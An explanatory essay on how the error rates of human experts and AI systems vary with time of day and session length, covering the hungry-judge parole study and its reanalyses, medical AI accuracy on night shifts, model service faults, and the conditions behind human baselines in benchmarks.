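| Rulings analysed | 1,112 | 804 |
| Days covered | 50 | 82 |
| Postponed cases | Counted as unfavourable | Left out |
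| Last 5% of each session | Left out of the graph | Included |
| Success rate from start to end of session | About 65% to nearly zero | About 60% to 30% |

The 30% applies to the last cases in long sessions. After adjustment, each additional case since the last break lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or about 12 points between the first case and the tenth. That drop matters a great deal to the tenth prisoner, but it is much smaller than a fall to zero.

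Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set the order of cases at random. This seems to conflict with the interviews by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, and with the earlier claim that the order depended on lawyers' arrival times. Better evidence for random ordering comes from the prisoners' files, where eleven of the twelve characteristics that Meier and colleagues checked, including the number of prison terms and behaviour in prison, did not vary significantly with a prisoner's place in the session.

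Having a lawyer was the exception, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said. The first three prisoners in a session were about 17 percentage points more likely than later ones to have a lawyer, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two suggests that lawyers account for only about three points of the difference in parole rates between early and late cases. Meier and colleagues also found the decline when they looked separately at prisoners with and without lawyers.

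Session planning does not seem to be the main cause either. If judges put off long cases until after a break, cases at the start of a session should take longer than those at the end, but they took about the same time. The decline shrank but remained sizeable when Meier and colleagues left out the first three or last three cases of each session.

This is the best evidence that the effect is real, but it is not an independent replication, because two of the researchers, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, also worked on the original study. A confidentiality agreement also prevents the team from distributing the data. The pattern does not seem to hold everywhere. Meier and colleagues cite a study of asylum judges, who heard up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants.

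### Lost sleep and hot weather

Clocks in most of the United States go forward one Sunday in spring, and people sleep about 40 minutes less on average that night. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) used this as a natural experiment, comparing sentences that federal judges gave between 1992 and 2003. Prison sentences on the Monday after the change were about 5% longer than on the Mondays before and after it. There was no difference on the other weekdays of that week, or in autumn, when people gain an hour, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences*.

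A reanalysis did not support the finding. In the comment *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, Spamann (2018) found that the published numbers came from a different statistical model from the one the article described. The described model was better in theory but gave no significant result. Spamann also examined sentences from 2004 to 2016 and found no evidence of the effect. In a 2017 draft of the comment, Spamann reported that sentences on the Mondays in question were, if anything, shorter in this later period.

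Spamann also objected that Cho and colleagues measured only the length of prison sentences and left out alternatives such as probation. Suppose that a judge normally gives two burglars 12 months each and a shoplifter 3 months, an average of 9 months. If the judge gives the shoplifter probation instead one Monday, the average prison sentence rises to 12 months, although the judge has become more lenient. When Spamann accounted for the choice between prison and no prison, the effect became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant.

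The dispute over hot weather, which Roodman (2025) reviewed in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, went much the same way. Heyes and Saberian had reported that American immigration judges granted asylum about 6.5% less often for every 10°F rise in the outdoor temperature, based on cases from 2000 to 2004. Spamann found that they had averaged the weather over the wrong hours by using Greenwich time, and had used weather from Arlington, Texas, for the court in Arlington, Virginia. Correcting these and other errors cut the estimate by two-thirds and left it indistinguishable from zero. In data from 1990 to 2019, the estimate changed direction.

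Heyes and Saberian accepted many of the corrections but recovered their result by leaving out Chinese applicants, arguing that a special law gave judges less discretion in those cases. Roodman found no sign of reduced discretion, since judges differed from one another just as much over Chinese applicants as over others. He sided with Spamann and concluded that the original finding probably came from publication bias or some other selection of results. Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. One in New South Wales found that heat had essentially no effect on criminal cases, while one in Texas found fewer dismissals and longer sentences on days above 90°F.

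### When is a harsher ruling an error?

A change in parole rulings over the day does not by itself show a change in the error rate. Parole rulings, unlike scans, rarely get a second reading that could reveal a mistake. When a judge refuses parole, nobody finds out what the prisoner would have done outside. Even if a released prisoner commits another crime, the decision to grant parole may have been reasonable on the evidence at the time.

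Researchers can more directly measure inconsistency, meaning different outcomes for similar cases. Danziger and colleagues compared men who had no earlier prison terms and had a rehabilitation programme to go to. Depending on how long the men had served, 52% to 63% of those among the first three in a session succeeded, compared with 9% to 27% of those among the last three. Some of these groups contained fewer than 20 men, and the comparison has the same weaknesses as the rest of the study.

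If judges decide similar cases differently early and late in a session, some of their decisions are wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether they make more errors early or late. Suppose that judges grant 60% of parole requests early in a session and 30% late, and that the two groups of prisoners are equally deserving. If all the prisoners deserved parole, the judges were wrong in 40% of the early cases and 70% of the late ones. If none did, the judges were wrong in 60% of the early cases and 30% of the late ones, so they made fewer errors when they were tired.

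The truth is probably in between, but we can calculate a minimum error rate. If a share *q* of each group deserved parole, the early error rate is at least |0.6 − *q*| and the late one at least |0.3 − *q*|. These add up to at least 0.3 for any *q*, so with equal numbers of early and late cases, the judges would have decided at least 15% of them wrongly.

Reversals on appeal are closer to a second reading. But losing parties don't appeal every case, and the judges who hear appeals have tendencies of their own. In *Does the Judge Matter?*, Eisenberg, Fisher and Rosen-Zvi tried to separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the cases in 1,410 criminal appeals to Israel's Supreme Court. The court assigns cases partly at random, but specialisation, seniority and workload also affect who gets them. If researchers can adjust for those factors, the remaining differences in outcomes come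 from the judges.

Reoffending gives a more practical test, but a simple comparison is misleading because judges try to release the safer prisoners. In Meier and colleagues' data, 37% of paroled prisoners later returned to prison, compared with 50% of those who served their full terms. A gap would exist even if parole itself made no difference.

Meier and colleagues avoided this problem by using the order of cases as a kind of lottery. Each later place in a session lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points and raised the chance of returning to prison by 0.89 points. If a prisoner's place affected reoffending only through the parole decision, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of parole. By this estimate, parole lowered the chance of returning to prison by about 64 percentage points for prisoners whose release depended on their place in the session.

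That number is too large to take literally, though the direction of the effect is more believable. It would mean that at least 64% of these prisoners would have gone back to prison if they had been refused parole, whereas 42% of the whole sample did go back. The margin of error runs from 13 points to more than 100, and a reduction of more than 100 points is impossible.

If the direction is right, many of the refusals late in a session were mistakes, at least for public safety. But Israeli law also requires parole judges to consider the severity of the offence, and a judge might refuse parole for that reason even if release would slightly lower the risk of another crime.

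### Are hungry judges an argument for AI?

Many people have treated the parole study as a reason to bring AI into courts. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) found this argument in academic articles, policy papers and opinion pieces. One reader commented below the Association for Psychological Science's article that the parole and sleep findings made it "obvious" that AI should replace judges. When critics warn that a program for predicting reoffending may be biased, its defenders often answer that judges are biased too, and that their rulings depend on when they last ate.

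Chatziathanasiou, a legal scholar, has two objections. The first is that the evidence is too doubtful to define the problem that AI is supposed to solve. Software can disadvantage an ethnic group even if race is not among its inputs, because other inputs are correlated with race. Companies may also keep its workings secret, and judges may trust it too much. A court has to weigh these risks against the benefits, and almost any program looks attractive compared with a judge who keeps people in prison out of hunger. The second objection is that making the justice system look worse than it is damages public trust.

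The first objection is right about the famous fall from 65% to zero. It shouldn't be used as a human baseline, since lawyers, session planning and the treatment of the last cases may all have exaggerated it. But Chatziathanasiou wrote before the 2025 paper, and that paper makes it harder to dismiss the whole pattern as spurious. The objection about trust depends on the first one. If judges really do become harsher as a session goes on, the public should know, because hiding it would be a poor way to earn trust.

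Supporters of AI can reply that the case against human judges does not depend on the findings about hunger. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed a wide range of experiments and field studies and concluded that several factors outside the law influence judges. The differences between asylum judges in Roodman's review do not depend on the weather findings. Chatziathanasiou accepts that human bias may be a valid argument for automated aids and objects only to using the hungry-judge findings to support it.

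This reply is stronger than the original argument, but some of its evidence needs the same scrutiny. Campbell (2023) lists studies that link sentences to media coverage, elections, sports results and the weather, and describes the parole finding as perhaps "the most well-documented example" of such influences. A long list of findings is less convincing if several would shrink or disappear when re-examined.

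Evidence of ethnic bias also depends on the analysis. Danziger and colleagues found no significant difference between Jewish and Arab prisoners. *Access to Justice via Parole*, a study of 2,361 Israeli cases, found lower odds of parole for the minority group, but only after adjusting for other factors.

Even solid evidence that judges are inconsistent would not show that a program decides better. A program that refused every request would be perfectly consistent, but it would keep every deserving prisoner in jail. To justify using a program, a court would need evidence that its decisions are better, such as fewer people reoffending when it releases as many prisoners as judges do. If judges become harsher the longer they go without a break, a simpler remedy is to require more breaks, as Meier and colleagues suggest.

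## Do AI systems have worse hours too?

An AI program's error rate can change with the hour, even though the model, the fixed set of numbers that turns an input into an answer, has no body clock. Different patients arrive at night and staff may run fewer tests, so the model's inputs can change. The computer service that runs the model can also break down or switch to a new version. Few studies have measured the accuracy of medical AI by hour, and their results conflict.

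### Accuracy by shift

The clearest report of an AI system performing worse at night comes from a Turkish hospital. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Damar, Yaman and Gokdemir (2026) tested a commercial program that detects brain bleeding on CT scans. Among 375 emergency patients, its accuracy was 93.4% by day, 92.0% in the evening and 89.6% at night. The program took about 12 minutes per scan on every shift. The researchers suspect that the night patients were more complex and that their scans had more technical flaws, but they did not test this.

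The night result is based on only 96 scans. The program got about ten of them wrong, compared with about six expected from its daytime error rate. Damar and colleagues describe the shift results as hypothesis-generating. The specificity figures are also hard to reconcile, at 91.2%, 89.7% and 87.1% on the three shifts but 87.9% overall. For the overall figure to be that low, almost every night scan would have to be free of bleeding, but 63% of patients in the study had a bleed.

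Some of the errors attributed to the program could have been made by tired humans. The study usually treated the report of the one radiologist on duty as the correct answer, so if that radiologist missed a bleed at 4 a.m. and the program found it, the study counted a false alarm.

A French study, *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by having two radiologists review every scan afterwards without seeing the program's answers. It tested a different program, which was 95.2% accurate on the 164 scans taken between midnight and 8:30 a.m., compared with 91.6% on all 682 scans. These results show no sign that the program did worse at night, but only 21 of the night patients had a bleed. The program detected 19 of those, so its sensitivity at night could plausibly be anywhere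 from 71% to 97%.

The largest comparison used a model that predicts whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed. In *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department*, Van Der Haas, Roskamp and colleagues (2026) tested it on the records of 47,307 visits to a Dutch hospital. It predicted correctly for 75% of patients who arrived between midnight and 6 a.m. and for 78% of those who arrived between noon and 6 p.m.

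That gap is small, but the kinds of error changed more. At night the model missed 13% of the patients who needed a bed, compared with 21% in the afternoon. But it wrongly predicted admission for 35% of the night patients who went home, compared with 22% in the afternoon. Outcomes were also harder to predict at night. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 55% of the time at night and 62% in the afternoon, so the model improved on guessing by more at night.

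A study from Beijing covers only the daytime, but it shows how a program can help to check whether cases are harder at some hours. Sun, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection*, ran a program on CT scans that pairs of radiologists had reported between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. The radiologists' accuracy was 41% for possible fractures reported between 9 and 11 a.m. and 59% for those reported at other times. The program's accuracy on the same scans was 66% and 71%. If the late-morning cases had been much harder, the program should have done much worse on them too. This check is only rough, because different fractures are difficult for people and for programs.

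Many evaluations report speed instead of accuracy by hour, but a fast answer at 4 a.m. is useful only if it is right. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* charts how many chest X-rays a hospital took at each hour and gives the median time to a result, which was 10.6 seconds for the program and 3.3 hours for a radiologist's report. Hospitals have the records for larger comparisons. For example, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked 117,063 time-stamped scans for lung clots in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*.

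### Different patients and poorer images

Poorer images could cause a program to make more errors at night. Staff may use a portable machine to X-ray patients in bed if they are too ill to be moved, and restless patients may blur a CT scan. In the Turkish study, 5 of the program's 17 false alarms came from patient movement or from streaks that dense bone leaves on a scan. Neither brain-bleed study shows whether flawed images were more common at night, so this explanation is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

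The evidence for case mix is better. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) describe MedLog, a standard way for hospitals to record every use of an AI program. Each record includes the time, the model version, the inputs, the answer and, where possible, what happened next. The researchers tried it with four programs already in use.

One AI model predicts which patients will miss their appointments at a New York hospital group. For morning, afternoon and night appointments, it predicted too many absences, by 5 to 13 percentage points. For appointments between 5 and 10 p.m., it predicted far too few. Patients missed 58.5% of these appointments, but the model predicted 31.7% on average. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of the evening appointments but only 5.9% of the others, so the evening mix of patients was rare in the model's training data.

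Only 2,122 of the 2.9 million predictions were for evening appointments, so overall accuracy would be almost the same whether the evening predictions were excellent or useless.

Night can also make a program's task easier. In a Vietnamese hospital, Noori and colleagues studied a model that uses pulse readings from a wearable sensor to warn that a tetanus patient is getting worse. The stated probability was at least 90% for 39.8% of night alerts, compared with 14.6% of daytime alerts. One possible reason is that nurses move and treat patients more during the day, which disturbs the signal. The study had only 15 patients and did not compare how often the day and night alerts were correct, so it shows that the model was more confident at night, but not whether it was more accurate.

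### A risk score that fell as its data aged

The most worrying example in the MedLog study is BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. One of its inputs is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Staff have to draw blood to measure it, so the model relies on an old result between tests. Over 114 days, MedLog stored 223,840 BEACON predictions for 212 patients.

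Noori and colleagues looked at the predictions made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when the risk score should have been high. The average score was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor looking at the lower score would have thought the patient safe.

This probably happened because the model had learned from doctors' habits as well as from patients' physical condition. Doctors order tests more often for patients who worry them, so in the training data a long gap between tests usually meant a patient was doing well. That inference fails when the gap has another cause, such as a busy nurse.

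BEACON's developers tested for this problem before the model went into use and found only a minor effect. But their test left out the times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when the problem is worst. This is a good reason not to rely on results from a cleaned-up dataset.

The fall in the score may overstate the harm, because the comparison is between different moments and often different patients. Some patients with old test results may have looked healthy until shortly before they collapsed, and a doctor would then have underestimated their risk too. Noori and colleagues sorted the scores by the age of the data, not the time of day, so an overnight drop is an inference, though a reasonable one for any ward that takes fewer blood samples between midnight and morning.

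The problem could make itself worse. In the four hours after a BEACON alarm, staff ordered a lactate test 74% of the time, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. They may have been responding to the alarm, or they may have noticed the same decline on their own. If alarms do prompt tests, a patient with a falsely low score will go longer without a test, and the score will fall further.

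BEACON also performed poorly in the first hour after a patient's admission, a problem unrelated to the time of day. It gave 16.5% of its alarms in that hour, at about the same rate for patients who later deteriorated as for those who stayed stable. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors, who were already paying close attention to new patients.

### Faults, updates and busy servers

Hospitals and companies often use large language models over the internet. The models run on the provider's computers, so a fault there can make the answers worse even if the models themselves haven't changed.

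Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in a status report, *Model output quality* (2025), that the quality of some models' answers had dropped, and declared the problem resolved on 17 September. Three separate faults, which had come and gone since August, caused the drop. According to InfoQ (2025), the worst hour was on 31 August, when 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to the wrong servers. That day was a Sunday, so anyone comparing weekdays with weekends that week could have found a weekend effect that was only a coincidence.

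In April 2026 Anthropic traced a second set of complaints to three changes in its programming tool, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that one change reduced how long the model reasoned by default, to shorten users' waits. Another told the model to keep its answers short, which a later test found lowered scores by 3%. The company's tests missed the problems at first, partly because each change affected different users at different times.

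Outages are easier to notice, because the user usually gets no answer rather than a wrong one. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes a fault that began at about 8 a.m. Greenwich time on a Sunday in January. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) describes one that lasted nearly two and a half hours on a Wednesday afternoon in February. During an outage at noon, a hospital could hand the work to its radiologists, but at 4 a.m. there might be nobody to take over if it had cut its night staff because it had the program.

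These faults happened at irregular times. A regular daily pattern would need a regular cause, and the obvious candidate is demand, which peaks in working hours. A provider with too many requests could save computing power by shortening the inputs or sending some requests to a version of the model that needs less. Anthropic says it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

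Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested whether the performance of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, varied with the time of day and day of the week. They gave the same version of the model the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months in 2025. Its average score was 0.63 out of 1. They concluded that daily and weekly rhythms accounted for 20% of the variation in the average score for each set of ten answers, enough to move the score by up to 0.14.

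The published figures give reasons to doubt this. The analysis checked about 87 possible rhythms, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, so about four would be expected to look significant even if there were no rhythm, and the study found six. None was at exactly 24 hours, although Tschisgale and Wulff argue that a daily rhythm that differed between weekdays and weekends would appear at about 21 and 28 hours instead. They found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

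The averages also vary about as much as chance alone would produce. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so if the model's ability never changed, averages of ten answers would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or about 0.0068. The variance implied by the study's figures is about 0.0069. That leaves very little variation for any rhythm to explain, though a small rhythm could still exist.

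Other tests have not found a regular pattern. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but the quality of its work stayed fairly stable over five days. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave many current models about a hundred small tasks once a day. Scores changed enough over two weeks in August 2026 to alter the rankings, but no model steadily improved or declined. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly two days before OpenAI announced changes to the model. The tests ran at the same time each day, so they could detect changes between days but not within a day.

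### Long runs

AI agents, which carry out long jobs in many steps and use their own earlier output as input, may have a counterpart to time on task. An agent may do a long job badly even if its error rate never rises. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that nobody corrects, 63% of 100-step jobs will contain at least one. A radiologist is likewise more likely to make an error on a busier shift because there are more scans to read.

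A real decline would mean that later steps were riskier than earlier ones. This could happen because an agent works from a written record of what it has done, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text. When the record gets too long, the software has to cut or summarise it, and the agent may lose the reasons for its earlier decisions.

One of the Claude Code faults made the agent worse after a break, whereas people usually do better after one. To save time, Anthropic had changed the software to delete the model's older reasoning once if a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every later turn. The agent kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and it made odd choices of tools. Anthropic introduced the bug on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April.

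This shows how an agent can get worse during a job, but it was a fault, so it does not show how much agents decline in normal use. A fair test would be to give an agent the same small task early in some jobs and late in others, then compare the error rates.

### Scattered and repeated errors

An AI program and a group of doctors with the same error rate may still have different patterns of errors. What a tired doctor misses varies from day to day, while a program with a systematic error repeats it at every hour and in every hospital that uses the program.

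Suppose two programs each read 10,000 scans, a fifth of them at night, and each gets 300 wrong. Program A's errors are random. Program B's errors all come from one rare condition, which it always misses. The condition appears in 300 of the scans and is more common at night.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all scans | 3% | 3% |
| Errors by day (8,000 scans) | 240 (3%) | 180 (2.25%) |
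| Errors at night (2,000 scans) | 60 (3%) | 120 (6%) |
| Patients with the rare condition missed | 9 of 300 | 300 of 300 |

Program B is much worse at night, although the program itself doesn't change. A second reader as skilled as A, whose errors were also random, would overlook only about 9 of A's 300 mistakes. A second copy of B would overlook all 300 of B's mistakes, but a doctor who knew the rare condition could catch every case.

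Real systems fall between A and B. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study by Mehta in which agents' success rate was 60% on a single run but 25% when they had to succeed eight times. If every task had an independent 60% chance of success on each run, the agents would succeed eight times in a row on only 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸). The actual figure of 25% means the agents reliably managed some tasks and kept failing at others. Similarly, a language model that extracted information for reports on sepsis in San Diego gave matching answers 95.4% of the time when given the same question repeatedly. Taking a majority vote among such answers removes occasional slips but leaves any mistake the model makes consistently.

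People have shared blind spots too. In the Beijing study, two radiologists, one of them senior, read every scan and together missed 58 of the 188 patients with broken ribs. Both the radiologists and the program did badly on the uppermost ribs and on old, healed fractures. But the program found 85% of fresh fractures in which the bone had barely moved, while the radiologists found 47%. The program was less accurate for older patients, but the radiologists were not.

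The French night shift is a small example of people and software making different errors. Trainee radiologists working without the program missed three of the 21 bleeds. The program found two of those three but missed one that the trainees had found. It also raised about six false alarms, compared with the trainees' one, so it made about twice as many errors in total.

Repeated errors have the advantage that one change can fix them everywhere at once, whereas no rule can stop a hundred tired doctors from each missing something different. The Bern hospital, for example, dealt with BEACON's first-hour alarms by adding a single rule.

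### What to measure before assuming a flat error rate

An evaluator can test whether errors come from the service or its inputs by running the same cases through the system at every hour of the week. Since the cases are fixed, any regular change in the results must come from the service or the model version. If the results don't change but accuracy on real patients still falls at night, the cause lies in the patients, the images or the age of the data. Checking the age of the data requires a log of when each input was recorded and when the program used it.

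Rested experts should decide the correct answers without knowing when each case came in or what the program found. Otherwise, mistakes people make at night will distort the program's score.

Missing results should also be counted. Mabit and colleagues excluded 67 of 749 adult scans (9%) because no AI result was available, a share slightly higher than the program's error rate on the rest. Excluding these scans makes sense when measuring how well the program reads scans, but a hospital that plans to rely on it at night needs to know how often it will get no reading and whether those failures tend to occur together.

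The sample also has to be large enough. Both brain-bleed programs were wrong about 8% of the time overall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% by day to 12% at night, a study would need about 880 scans from each period. The Turkish study had 96 night scans and the French study had 164. Finding a blind spot like Program B's depends instead on having enough cases of each important condition, and a rare condition may appear only a few times a year on any hospital's night shift.

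## Which humans are AI systems compared with today?

Researchers usually compare an AI system with people who know they are being tested. In medicine, the test conditions can change the human score by more than a night shift does, raising it in some studies and lowering it in others. In automated driving, by contrast, regulators and companies have deliberately chosen a reference driver who is never drowsy. Crash statistics also allow a comparison with real drivers, some of whom are drowsy.

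### People in general benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring AI systems, and many benchmarks include a human score for comparison, called a human baseline. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for these baselines and used it to review 115 of them for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. They concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models. This makes many claims of "super-human" performance hard to assess.

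*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the papers that introduced 101 benchmarks in which a model answers questions about images. Fifty-two of the papers gave no human score. Only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test, and only one gave the resolution of their screens. Kang and colleagues point out that the tests may still have been careful, since a paper can omit such details.

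To measure how much such details matter, they then gave 100 people online a selection of two-choice questions about 960 images. They varied how long each image stayed on the screen and whether the question appeared before the image.

| Viewing time | Question shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 seconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 0.08 seconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as the person liked | After the image | 75.8% |
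| As long as the person liked | Before the image | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 AI models that Kang and colleagues tested did better than the people in the first row, but only six did better than those in the last. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the human scores. Kang and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the viewing time, the order of question and image, the size of the image and several other conditions. Their list does not include the time of day or the participants' tiredness.

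A human score can also be too high. On one benchmark about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. Kang's participants scored 60.6% in the best of the four conditions, and guessing would have given 50%. They probably couldn't make out the smallest objects on an ordinary screen without zooming in.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for details of how many people took part in the human test, what qualifications they had and how the evaluators recruited them. It also calls for the testing conditions and any differences between the human test and the AI one. A developer could easily include the time of day and the length of the session among the testing conditions.

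The people chosen for comparison vary as much as the test conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of game-like puzzles, 486 members of the public with no special training made 2,893 attempts. They played for an average of about 53 minutes each, so the baseline provides little evidence of how people perform in their tenth hour of work.

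*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan research experiments, uses a much stronger human baseline. Its 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Oxford University, and each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best result became the baseline. If two experts each had an independent 50% chance of solving a task, at least one would solve it 75% of the time. A model could therefore match a typical expert and still score well below the baseline.

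The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with people's finished work instead of testing the people. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, such as product designs and animations, and bought most of the finished work from the freelancers who had done it. Evaluators compare an AI agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours, but nobody observed the work. A freelancer could have made a mistake at 2 a.m. and corrected it later that morning, and the comparison would include only the corrected file.

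This index also leaves out human failures, because Mazeika and colleagues included only projects that a professional had completed successfully, whereas real clients sometimes receive bad work or none. The automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the freelancer, therefore compares agents with successful freelancers rather than with everyone a client might hire. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

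### How a reader study differs from a shift

Most comparisons between doctors and diagnostic AI come from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases outside their normal work, often with no time limit and no queue of other scans waiting. A radiologist on shift has a growing queue of scans to read while also answering the telephone and discussing patients with the emergency department.

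The cases are different too, because researchers usually add extra diseased ones. An ordinary sample would contain too few. If 0.3% of women who come for screening have breast cancer, a study would need more than 33,000 mammograms to include 100 cancers. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* is a typical example. Its full collection of 4,813 chest X-rays contained only ten misplaced breathing tubes and 38 misplaced stomach tubes, so two radiologists, both co-authors, read a smaller set of 377 X-rays that included all the misplaced tubes.

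Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the mix of diseased and healthy cases, so enriching the sample should not affect them if readers judge each case the same way whatever they expect to find. But a person who has just seen ten cancers may look harder at the next shadow than one who has seen none all week.

Readers in a study also know that their answers will not send anyone for a biopsy. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced radiologists recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of cases for further tests when they had no limit on recalls. Australian screening services aim for about 10% at a woman's first visit. The paper suggests that the radiologists may have recalled more cases because their decisions affected no real patients and they expected many abnormal cases. They also lacked the patients' histories and earlier mammograms, which could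 have settled some doubts.

Missing information can make the human baseline too low. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* notes that radiologists in practice compare a scan with earlier ones and consider laboratory results, whereas most AI benchmarks use single images and narrow questions. A test that provides only the image may suit a program built to use only images.

### Do radiologists do better in the laboratory?

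The most direct comparison comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a large American hospital. They added them so slowly that the share of cancers in the daily work rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

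| | Normal work | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on healthy cases | 20% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were clearly visible to someone who expected to see a cancer. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to rarity. When a target is rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report it. The fall in false alarms during normal work fits this explanation, though it could have been due to chance.

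Besides the difference in rarity, the laboratory readers had no ordinary work to finish and knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues think low motivation is an unlikely cause of the misses, since doctors should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of rarity from the effects of interruptions or time pressure.

The difference between radiologists' performance in normal work and in the laboratory is larger than most differences between day and night. The radiologists missed 2.5 times as many cancers in normal work as in the laboratory, while Patel's fellows made about 1.5 times as many errors at night as by day. A program that found 80% of these cancers would do better than the radiologists did in normal work (70%) but worse than the same group did in the laboratory (88%).

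An earlier study suggests the opposite. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic, where their results also varied less from one radiologist to another.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. In that earlier study, the radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In another study with the same result, they had been able to use ultrasound and magnified images in the clinic. Radiologists should be expected to do worse without these tools.

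Soh and colleagues therefore kept the information readers had in the test as similar as they could to what they had in the clinic. Ten Australian readers each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work, with no time limit. Overall accuracy tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, and every statistically significant change in an individual reader's accuracy was an improvement. Most of the rise seemed to come from higher sensitivity, but that change was not statistically significant on its own.

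Some of that rise may come from how Soh and colleagues chose the cases. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed. This fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%, well below a good reader's usual level. Readers would probably have scored higher on a second reading under identical conditions, because some of the original misses were momentary lapses. Five other readers found 70% of the cancers in one of these sets.

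Evans's experiment does not have this problem, because neither set of readings determined which cases it included. It is the best evidence that radiologists look more sensitive in an enriched laboratory test than they are at work, and that they also raise more false alarms in the test. The effect could disappear or reverse if the laboratory takes away tools that they normally use. A published human score from a reader study can therefore be too high or too low, even apart from any effect of the time of day.

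### A triage agent and six clinicians

Two comparisons from 2026 show how these conditions affect particular claims. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested Sentinel, an AI agent that checks measurements chronically ill patients send in from home. It belongs to AnsibleHealth, an American monitoring company, and uses Claude Opus 4.6. For each reading of blood pressure, weight or blood oxygen, the agent searches the patient's records and chooses one of four levels, from "not an issue" to "emergency". An emergency means somebody should contact the patient within an hour.

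Three doctors and three nurse practitioners graded the same 500 readings, with three of the six grading each one. Kim and colleagues compared each clinician with the other two who graded the same reading, using only readings on which those two agreed. They judged the agent against the same pairs. The combined figure in the last row below adds up the individual clinicians' results.

| | Agent | Clinicians combined | Lowest and highest clinician |
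|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised | 97.5% | 60.0% | 13% and 80% |
| Emergencies and urgent cases recognised | 90.9% | 69.5% | 53% and 95% |
| Readings rated too severe | 18.9% | 16.3% | 5.2% and 33.6% |

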